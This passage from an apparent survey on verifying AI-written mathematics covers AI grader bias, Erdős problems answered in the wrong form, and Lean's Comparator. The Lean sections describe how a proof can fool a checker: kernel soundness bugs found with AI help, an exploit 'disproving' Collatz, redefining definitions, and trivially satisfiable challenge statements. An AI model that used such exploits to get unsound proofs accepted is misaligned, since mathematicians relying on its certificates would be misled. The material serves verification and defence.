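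Some models consistently marked too high. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave about 1.4 points too many on average, and Kimi K2.5 more than 2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave about 0.7 too few. Taking the most common of 16 marks improved agreement only slightly, because it doesn't remove a consistent bias.

Ospanov and colleagues did better by having the model defend every possible mark in writing and then rate how fair each defence was, with more ratings for the marks that looked most promising. This raised Gemini's agreement with the human marks from 0.46 to 0.63 and reduced its excess to about 0.3 points. The method needs a correct solution for comparison, so it can't grade a proof of an open problem. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than models' own errors, and stronger models have appeared since the test. The figures are therefore better evidence about the methods than about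 the best current graders.

### Euclid's propositions and an AI judge

Li, Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger test in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), in which models proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* again. They mainly wanted to compare which earlier results the models and Euclid relied on, and found that the models went back to definitions and axioms much more often. They had to remove invalid proofs before making the comparison, and used an AI judge to find them. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the *Elements* three times, producing 1,395 proofs.

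The judge was instructed to presume that a proof was valid and to report an error only if a required case was missing, a claim had no support, a citation was circular or empty, or an inference did not follow. If the judge was in doubt, the proof passed. A second check looked for contradictory claims about the positions of points, lines and circles. Checking each step separately could easily miss these contradictions, because every step of a geometric proof can look sound while the steps together describe an impossible figure.

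Together, the two checks flagged 29 proofs. Two of the paper's authors with mathematical training reviewed all 29 and found that 3 were correct. The three wrongly flagged proofs were of Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. The model had been given statements about square numbers only, but the human proof that the judge used for comparison also covers cubes. The judge therefore marked the cubes as a missing case, although the model had proved the full statement it was given. A reference solution can mislead a grader if it proves more than the question requires.

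The other 26 errors were real, so about 90% of the errors the judge reported were correctly identified, and the known error rate was just under 2%. It is much less clear how many errors the judge missed. The experts found no errors in 18 proofs chosen at random from the 371 that took a different route from Euclid's. But if 15% of those 371 proofs had been faulty, a sample of 18 would still have contained no faulty proof about 5% of the time. Li and colleagues report no expert check of the roughly 1,000 proofs that followed Euclid more closely. The judge found no errors in proofs by two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but the experts did not review those proofs.

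The team then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to prove the 26 failed cases again, giving it a summary of the error to avoid in each but no human proof. All 26 new proofs passed, though Li and colleagues do not say whether the experts read them. Most are probably correct, because the model had already produced an accepted proof of each proposition in at least one of the three original runs. Its errors look like occasional lapses, so trying again with a warning is a sensible remedy.

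### Trying until something passes

Repeated attempts are more dangerous when the system may be unable to find a correct proof. Suppose it submits 20 wrong proofs, and each independently passes the grader with probability 0.2, the same rate as for the grader that accepted 14 of 70 wrong proofs. The grader rejects all 20 with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, so the probability that at least one passes is about 0.99. Someone who sees only the accepted proof cannot tell how many attempts came before it, so anyone who publishes a proof selected by a grader should report the number of attempts.

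Requiring a proof to pass several checks helps if the checks are independent. If a wrong proof passes each check with probability 0.2, it passes three with probability 0.008, and the chance that at least one of 20 wrong attempts gets through is about 15%. But a correct proof that passes each check with probability 0.9 passes all three only 73% of the time. Nie and colleagues saw a severe form of this problem when they rejected a First Proof solution if any of 16 judgments was negative. Even with a limit of 10% on false rejections, the rule rejected too many valid solutions to be usable.

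### Several models and the same mistake

Repeated checks by one model are far from independent, because the model seems to miss the same errors each time it reads the same proof. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of votes on each First Proof solution from 16 to 64, the share of invalid solutions that voting could reject stayed at about 36%. More votes would have kept helping if the model's mistakes had been random. On the 16 proofs that Barkallah and colleagues tested, repeating the plain prompt found almost no additional errors, and repeating block verification raised the share of errors found only from 66% to 71%.

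Using models from different companies should help, but there is less evidence about how much. Schmitt and colleagues noticed that proofs by different models shared some shortcuts, and a model checking another model's proof may miss these. Nie and colleagues describe a mistake in an early version of a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, an old problem in number theory. OSVerify found the mistake, which human reviewers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. In this case OSVerify was also running on a leading commercial model, so the difference may have been in how it searched the paper rather than in what such models can recognize.

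The same team used OSVerify to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area of mathematics. OSVerify found that all 11 contained mistakes OpenAI's own models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main results held after corrections. Nie and colleagues do not say how many of OSVerify's other objections the experts rejected. The review is therefore good evidence that graders can find real errors in research papers, but it does not give a false-alarm rate.

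Cross-checking can be useful even if the models tend to miss the same errors. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes giving promising machine-written arguments to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong, and then reading the arguments critically. Agreement between the models is not independent confirmation, but, Idrissi writes, "their objections often save me time." This is one person's experience, but it fits the measurements. In the First Proof test, about three objections in four were right. An objection also directs the reader to a particular step, and the reader can often settle it by opening the cited paper or trying a small case. A grader's silence is much less useful, since even the better method missed a third of the errors that the referees had found.

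## The Erdős problems: correct proofs of the wrong statement or of known results

Graders and referees look mainly for errors, but a correct proof can still be worth little if it answers an easier question than the one intended or repeats a theorem from a forgotten paper. Both have happened often with the problems of Paul Erdős, who posed thousands before his death in 1996 and sometimes offered prize money for solutions.

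Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting these questions in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he made the list for himself and put it online only for convenience. By August 2026 the list contained 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

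The catalogue gave AI developers hundreds of short questions, mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, fields where language models do comparatively well. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of the 353 open problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The same month, an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, on unit distances.

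The problems vary enormously in difficulty, so a count of solved ones means little by itself. A specialist could answer some of them in an afternoon if asked. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, Bloom picked 68 open problems that he considered especially difficult and interesting. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. According to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

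Each entry also depends on Bloom's judgement. He marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and where Erdős was unclear, he chooses the most sensible version of the question.

### Ten solutions from the library

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT about it and got a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used the model to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

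Sellke announced that the ten problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* gives both wordings. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom's reply, which explained that "open" on his site means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it."

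Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. But Sawhney had been checking the literature, and the model gave him a reference. Weil, not the model, presented the results as discoveries. The search was useful, since it corrected ten entries in the catalogue. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, classify it as literature search and credit the model with finding papers by their concepts even when the terminology differs.

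Two months later, more careful people made a similar mistake. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved autonomously and no human had solved before. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had now made this mistake twice, and asked the site's members to search the literature more thoroughly.

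In January 2026 the pair solved problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. Tao wrote that the AI had solved it "in the spirit of the problem" as the site's community had reconstructed it, since people had first had to work out what Erdős was asking.

### Problem 124

At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the startup Harmonic, gave Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, the company's system for writing Lean proofs. Aristotle produced a complete proof within hours. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev posted that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute", according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. In the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Anh Nguyễn asked whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the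 formal statement was right and that the literature did not already contain a solution.

The problem concerns sets of different whole numbers, called bases, that are each at least 3 and for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked whether, for any such set, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases in which each power of each base appears at most once. For example, 20 = 3² + 4 + 7.

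The difficulty depends on whether 1, which is d⁰ for every base d, counts as a power. Erdős and three co-authors first published the question in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996), which excludes 1. Erdős repeated the question without this exclusion in two problem collections in 1997, and Aristotle proved this second version.

| | Proved by Aristotle | Harder version |
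| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Erdős's 1997 collections | Burr and colleagues, 1996 |
| Powers allowed | 1, d, d², … | dᵏ, dᵏ⁺¹, … for a fixed k of at least 1 |
| Further condition | none | no number above 1 divides every base |

The version with 1 follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Suppose a list of numbers in increasing order starts with 1, and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1. Then every positive whole number is a sum of entries, each used at most once. This holds because if sums of the earlier entries cover every number up to S, a new entry N that is at most S + 1 extends the range to S + N without a gap.

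For problem 124, the list contains the powers of all the bases, with 1 appearing once for each base. Take any entry N. If dᵐ is the first power of d that does not come before N in the list, the earlier powers of d add up to

1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (N − 1)/(d − 1),

because dᵐ is at least N. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least N − 1, since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So N exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by at most 1, which is what Brown's criterion requires.

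Without the 1s, this argument fails. For the bases 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, the list starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no combination of entries gives 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The estimate for the earlier entries also drops by 1 for each base, from N − 1 to N − 4. A proof must therefore show that the gaps eventually stop, and Brown's criterion does not help with that. The condition on common divisors is necessary because if 3 divided every base, it would also divide every sum. In the easier version, the 1s remove this obstacle.

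The two versions look almost the same in Lean. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a file in a public collection of conjectures in Lean, uses `sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0` in the easier version. The harder version replaces `0` with `k` and adds the conditions that k is not 0 and that the bases have no common divisor. In May 2026 the file listed the easier version as solved by Alexeev and Aristotle and the harder one as still a conjecture.

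Alexeev wrote that he believed the Lean statement was faithful to the problem on Bloom's page, and it was. The page matched something Erdős had published. The mismatch was between two of Erdős's own publications, so this was not a misformalization. Bloom suggested on the forum that Erdős might have meant the harder question in 1997 and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. He also noted, as some evidence against it, that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, so its authors may have overlooked it.

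Bloom confirmed that Aristotle's proof was correct and judged it to be at the level of competition problems. The problem had technically been open for almost 30 years, but he doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. He himself had just written it on the site and moved on.

### Seven hundred problems in a week

A few days later, from December 2 to 9, 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, the agent it later used for First Proof, on all 700 problems then listed as open in the catalogue. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's built-in checker, which evaluates proofs written in ordinary prose, marked 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded these responses, reaching a verdict on 200 and leaving 12 undecided, for example because the question was open-ended.

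| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 answered the wrong question. A perfect proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed solutions but accepted these 50.

Nine of the 13 remaining solutions were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of them there and worked out the other four itself, and people later located those four in the literature too. The last four solutions appeared to be new, but two of them settled only part of a problem. The team's experts thought that none of these four would make a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of student exercises.

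One of the four, on problem 1051, had mild mathematical interest. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution, and one rejected it because it justified an important deduction only by "standard comparison theorems". They could not settle the disagreement, so the paper uses a solution from another run.

The number of new results had once been as high as nine. It fell as the team searched the literature, again when outside experts read a draft, and once more after publication. No result was removed because of a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research*, a July 2026 survey, still reported the earlier split of five new solutions and eight from the literature. It also warned against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and some of the 700 problems were not really open. The figure also doesn't show how many correct solutions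 the checker missed, since nobody graded the 488 problems on which it passed nothing.

### Where the wrong questions came from

Most of the mismatches arose because Aletheia did not have the definitions on Bloom's site and used a different valid meaning of a technical term. One was "convolution", an operation that combines two functions by adding products of their values. Additive convolution takes the values at pairs of numbers that add to n, while Dirichlet convolution takes them at pairs that multiply to n.

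For example, let f be the function that is 1 at primes and 0 elsewhere, and suppose a problem asks whether the convolution of f with itself is positive at every even number greater than 2. With additive convolution, this is Goldbach's conjecture, but with Dirichlet convolution, the question is whether every such number is a product of two primes, and the answer is no because 8 isn't. A model that assumes Dirichlet convolution gives a correct answer to a question too trivial for anyone to have intended.

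Other mismatches came from copying errors on the website or from Erdős's own papers. The hardest to spot was in problem 75, which is about networks of points in which some pairs are joined. Erdős wanted a network that needs uncountably many colours if joined points must have different colours, even though every finite part contains a large set of points, no two of which are joined. Aletheia solved this using a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. Another Google model proved a stronger version that Erdős had also suggested.

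Outside experts then told the team that the problem was missing a condition. The network should have only ℵ₁ points, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity. The second model's network had more than that, so it did not answer the intended question. Bloom's site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out the condition. He had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper and in another from 1995.

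### Checking the question

Problems 75 and 124 show why a reader should compare a statement with every version its author published. For either problem, checking only the source of the flawed version would have revealed no discrepancy. Software can compare a Lean proof's statement with a reference version, but somebody still has to choose the right reference.

Small cases can reveal a mismatch without any historical research. In problem 124, Erdős asked only about *sufficiently large* numbers, which suggests that he expected some small exceptions. The version with 1s has none, since Brown's criterion covers every positive number. An author who knew this would have had no reason to add the qualification. Readers can also change a condition slightly and see whether the proof still works. Aristotle's theorem depends on starting at exponent 0, so trying exponent 1 shows a reader that the starting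 exponent matters and is worth looking up.

A very short solution to an old problem is a reason to check the problem's statement and the literature, but it doesn't show that the problem was misstated or the result already known. Feng and colleagues found the flaw in problem 124 more obvious than the one in problem 75 because the solution was so short. Buzzard also noted how short the proof was and argued that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. James Hanson, another forum member, objected that no theorem guarantees this, and that even Fermat's Last Theorem might have an elementary three-page proof. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao points out in his list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems that a short solution may also just mean that nobody had looked for one.

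Searching the literature took the Aletheia team longer than checking the proofs. The search is difficult partly because an earlier paper may describe the same fact in other words and never mention Erdős. Problem 1089 concerns how many points in a space of given dimension are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answered it in an offhand remark in 1981, apparently without knowing about the problem. The title of their paper refers to the size of an "s-distance subset", a set of points with only s different distances between them.

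These are two descriptions of the same quantity. In the plane, for example, the corners of a regular pentagon are five points with only two distances between them, and no six points have only two. A paper on s-distance sets would record the number 5, while the answer to Erdős's question is 6, the smallest number of points that forces a third distance. Someone who searched only for Erdős's wording could miss the paper.

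A solution can also predate the problem or appear outside the research literature. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Aletheia and later GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 397 with the same counterexample, but the problem turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Language models are good at this kind of search, but they can also reproduce a proof from their training data without citing its source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". The team read Aletheia's working for the four rediscovered solutions to check that it had not copied them directly. This check could not rule out indirect copying, because a model may have learned an argument during training. The second model's argument for the stronger version of problem 75 was essentially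 the one in the 1982 paper, and the team could not tell whether the model had rediscovered or copied it.

### Missing credit in OpenAI's ten results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten results by an unreleased version of its Astra model. One of them solved Erdős problem 183, and another solved problems 146 and 180. All ten had Lean certificates, and each was more significant than anything in the Aletheia sweep. OpenAI wrote in its original announcement that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, experts objected that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper citation, as Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

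One was a new upper limit on how densely balls of equal size can fill a space of very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that the paper presented as new, but which had appeared in a 2016 paper by Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, and a collaborator. Miller said that OpenAI was disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that this pointed to research misconduct.

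The other result was that non-sofic groups exist. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as we like, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. Astra's key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-wrote. Thom called the new proof "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and blamed the publicity around it. He thought the earlier papers showed that, contrary to the announcement, people had not been stuck on the problem.

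The two complaints differ in seriousness. If the proof about balls uses Miller's argument without credit, the fault is in the paper itself, and readers will attribute his idea to a machine. On the non-sofic groups, Fournier-Facio mainly objects to a false claim about the history of the problem. Neither complaint shows that anyone at OpenAI left out a source on purpose. But an author who doesn't know where a model got an argument has more reason to search the literature for it before calling it new.

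OpenAI removed the claim about a decade without progress from *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The revised version describes each result as solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. It states that the model generated the arguments, and that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and take responsibility for their correctness. It adds that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would be a misrepresentation.

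That passage is about whether a person or a model should get credit, while Miller's complaint was about credit for earlier work. In February, Feng and colleagues had taken a different position, that mathematics papers should always have human authors because someone must answer for the attributions as well as the mathematics. The two positions can be reconciled, since a paper can state that a model found the proof and still name a person who is responsible for its references.

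## What a Lean certificate guarantees: the community's standards and the Comparator tool

A Lean certificate, like those for OpenAI's ten results, can spare experts from looking for errors in a proof, provided someone has rechecked it properly. In December 2025, when Rute opened the forum thread on unsolved problems, the Lean community had not agreed on what a proper recheck involved. Rute thought the community lacked even a clear notion of correctness for proofs by people or AI systems that might exploit quirks of Lean.

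Niels Voss, another participant in the thread, posted a list of earlier exploits of this kind. In 2023 Jannis Limperg had produced a proof of `False`, a statement that is false by definition and implies every other statement, and `#print axioms` had shown nothing wrong. Lean runs an author's tactics and other programs while it compiles a file, and such a program can tamper with Lean's record of the theorems it has accepted. In 2025 a reader noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model that writes Lean, were invalid because they exploited a bug in an old version of Lean. The bug meant that a search command that found nothing could insert `sorry` without a warning. `#print axioms` would have exposed these proofs.

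Harmonic's system had used the command `native_decide` in its solutions to olympiad problems. This command runs a compiled program and accepts the output as proof, so the reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. People had already used compiler bugs to prove `False`. Kim Morrison checked Harmonic's uses by hand and found them acceptable. Boris Alexeev, who had given Erdős problem 124 to the same system, said in the thread that he had unknowingly posted proofs containing `native_decide`.

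Rute wanted clearer guidance, standard files stating famous open problems, and thorough testing of Comparator, a new checking tool he considered "at best, in beta". He was willing to accept an extra axiom if it isolated an important earlier theorem that was too hard to verify in Lean, but warned that each added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Timothy Chow suggested starting with well-known conjectures, because the community can agree on their formal statements in advance. For an ordinary lemma in a preprint, a referee would have to compare the Lean version with the text, which Chow considered much harder.

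The timeline on Lean's website dates Comparator's launch to June 2026, and by August Anthropic was calling it "the standard validation tool". In November Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, set out four questions to ask about a Lean project, especially one written by AI: whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Comparator can check all but the first. Nine days after the post, the Lean and Mathlib communities applied the same four criteria to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

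### How Comparator works

Comparator needs two files. The person checking the proof supplies the challenge file, which fixes the statement. For the twin prime conjecture, nine lines are enough:

```
import Mathlib

/-- There are infinitely many twin primes. -/
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ,
      n < p ∧
      p.Prime ∧
      (p + 2).Prime := by
  sorry
```

In words, for every natural number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. The `sorry` does no harm here because the file only has to state the theorem. The author of the proof supplies the solution file, which contains the same theorem with a real proof and any number of extra lemmas and definitions. A short configuration file names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones. According to the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, the program then works through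 these steps:

1. It compiles the challenge file in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which code can read files but can write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder.
2. It exports the result as plain data that lists the definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean's basic logic.
3. It compiles and exports the solution file in the same way.
4. It compares the two exports. The theorem must have the same statement in both, and every definition that the statement uses must also be the same.
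5. It looks for axioms in the solution's proof and rejects any that are not on the list.
6. It replays the exported solution through the kernel, which checks everything again. The user can also have nanoda, an independently written kernel, check the export.

The fourth step is necessary because a solution can change the meaning of a theorem without changing its wording. A solution file that doesn't import Mathlib could define `Nat.Prime` so that every number is prime, then repeat the statement above character for character. The proof would be trivial, but Comparator would find that the two files define "prime" differently. The fifth step catches both `sorry` and `native_decide`, since each depends on an axiom outside the standard three. In the last step, the kernel checks the proof from exported data, which contains no programs to run, so a trick like Limperg's can't affect it.

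If Comparator succeeds, the solution proves the statement in the challenge file, uses only the permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's check, provided that several conditions hold. The user must trust the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's configuration, and must not have compiled the solution on the same files beforehand, since its code could have altered the challenge. The export program must be compatible with the project's version of Lean, the sandbox must work, and the user must not run Comparator with administrator rights. The kernel must also be correct, although if nanoda is switched on, it is enough for one of the two kernels to be correct.

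Comparator has since become easier to run. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives instructions for the `lake comparator` command in Lean 4.36. The command can start from exported files, so nobody has to recompile the author's code. A second program also compares statements independently, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that both programs found the same match in that case.

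### Kernel faults in the summer of 2026

For years people found very few bugs that could make the kernel accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in such bugs in 2026, when language models became very good at finding them. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the July 22 release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could use it to get any theorem accepted, but only while running in the same process as the kernel. The bug therefore did not affect Comparator.

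Three days later Ramana Kumar published the exploit mentioned at the start, as a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, eventually gives 1. Kumar's file, produced with AI assistance, contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Lean's developers warned that the exploit worked even against Comparator, because the fault survived the export to plain data.

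Nanoda accepted the disproof too. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in a week-old copy of nanoda. That bug was already gone from the current copy. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. De Moura and his colleagues pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the exploit.

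In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against the whole approach. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down as well. De Moura drew the opposite conclusion, because the false proof had needed two different bugs in two programs and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it.

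Evidence from the following month partly supports each of them. The August 21 release notes of Lean (2026) describe a fault in how the kernel reused its earlier comparisons of expressions. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found it with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent had used it to construct two false proofs. Nanoda rejected both. It also wasn't vulnerable to a separate attack that corrupted the official kernel's memory, but it accepted a false proof that exploited a third fault, because its own code contained the same mistake. Lean's developers believed that another checker, lean4lean, was free of that mistake, although it had shared the July fault because its developer had ported that part from the official kernel. An additional checker is useful only where it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, and writing its code separately makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee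 it.

The developers fixed all these faults, added new checks, and limited the size of numbers the kernel will compute with. A certificate that passed an older version may therefore need rechecking. *From Solvers to Research* recommends that anyone assessing a machine proof record the exact environment that accepted it, and this is a practical reason to do so.

Lean can also fail outside the kernel. In September the security company Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). It had used GPT-5.6 to find a fault in a function that handles text, and Lean's developers patched the fault in the next version.

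### Kernels with their own correctness proofs

Adding more checkers lowers the risk of a shared mistake, but a proof that a checker works can rule out a whole class of mistakes. Mario Carneiro began that kind of verification with lean4lean, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the work had already exposed a bug in Lean's kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) announced `lake check`, a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. A stricter mode adds four more kernels, including nanoda, lean4lean and a new one called con-leche. Claude wrote con-leche and a proof that it is consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean.

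"Consistent" here means that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, set theory contains objects that make them all true. Nothing makes `False` true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it unless set theory contains a contradiction. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates set theory into a type theory closely related to Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The second translation requires very large infinite sets that the usual axioms don't prove to exist.

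The consistency proof leaves some reasons for doubt. Lean's official kernel checked it, so in principle a bug in that kernel could have hidden a mistake. The proof also covers only con-leche's source code, which a compiler bug could still turn into a faulty program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A false theorem would probably pass both programs only if two unrelated compilers had matching bugs. The extra checking takes little time, since con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

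Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. One developer's experience can't rule out such cases, but he is well placed to hear of them. The DeepSeek proofs are not a clear exception, because their bug was in a search command, not in the kernel.

*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager* bets that, within a year of the post, an AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users before anyone discovers that it is flawed. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the formal statement. Alexeev had already called such misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat, and stronger kernels do not prevent it.

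### How a formal statement goes wrong

Comparator assumes that the challenge file correctly states what somebody wanted to prove. A statement that looks correct can easily mean something else, partly because of Lean's junk values. For example, Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0.

Suppose someone writes the challenge for the twin prime conjecture in a different way:

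```
theorem close_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧
      n < p ∧ n < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (q - p) ^ 2 ≤ 4 := by
  sorry
```

The author wants two different primes above n that are at most 2 apart, and squares the difference so that it doesn't matter which prime is larger. In ordinary arithmetic this is equivalent to the twin prime conjecture, because primes greater than 2 are odd and two different ones can't be 1 apart. But when Lean subtracts natural numbers, q − p is 0 whenever q is smaller than p. For n = 100, if q = 101 and p = 113, the square of the difference should be 144, but Lean computes 0, which is at most 4. The theorem therefore requires only that there are two primes above every n, which Euclid proved. Writing `(q : ℤ) - p` would fix the statement by making Lean subtract integers.

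Division can have the same effect. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so it accepts a proof that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, although no number has 0 as its reciprocal. The convention can also make a familiar statement false. In Lean, 0/0 is 0, so the statement that x/x = 1 for real x needs the hypothesis that x is not 0.

Lean also counts zero as a natural number. The Xena post gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers instead of only positive ones, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is less dangerous than the one about twin primes. Nobody can prove a false statement, and repeated failures may lead someone to recheck it, whereas an accidentally trivial statement gets a proof that looks like a success.

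*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates both errors with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, and is false for the empty set. Another is trivially true, since choosing y = x proves it. This can happen when an author reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". The theorem requires one point y where the function's value is at least as large as its value at every x, but the reversed statement allows a different y for each x.

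Some Comparator challenges also leave a definition for solvers to fill in, which lets them prove too little in another way. In the documentation's example, the solver must prove that `RiemannHypothesis` is equivalent to `ChallengeSolution`, and is supposed to define `ChallengeSolution` as true or false. A solver can instead define it as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation requires an additional checker, possibly a person, for every challenge of this type.

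### Nine lines or ten thousand

A mathematician who has learned some Lean can check the first twin prime file in a minute. It has nine lines and uses only Mathlib's definitions, which experts have reviewed and other theorems depend on. The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is almost as easy to read, because Mathlib defines the zeta function.

Other theorems need concepts that Mathlib doesn't have. According to the Xena post, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib in November 2026. An error in any relevant definition could make the formal statement false or easy to prove. A Comparator challenge would treat all of that code as trusted, so an expert would have to read it first.

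The company Axiom faced the same difficulty with its formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the groups from which every finite group can be built. Most of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to none of the infinite families, are not in Mathlib. The theorem takes a few lines, but the file imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

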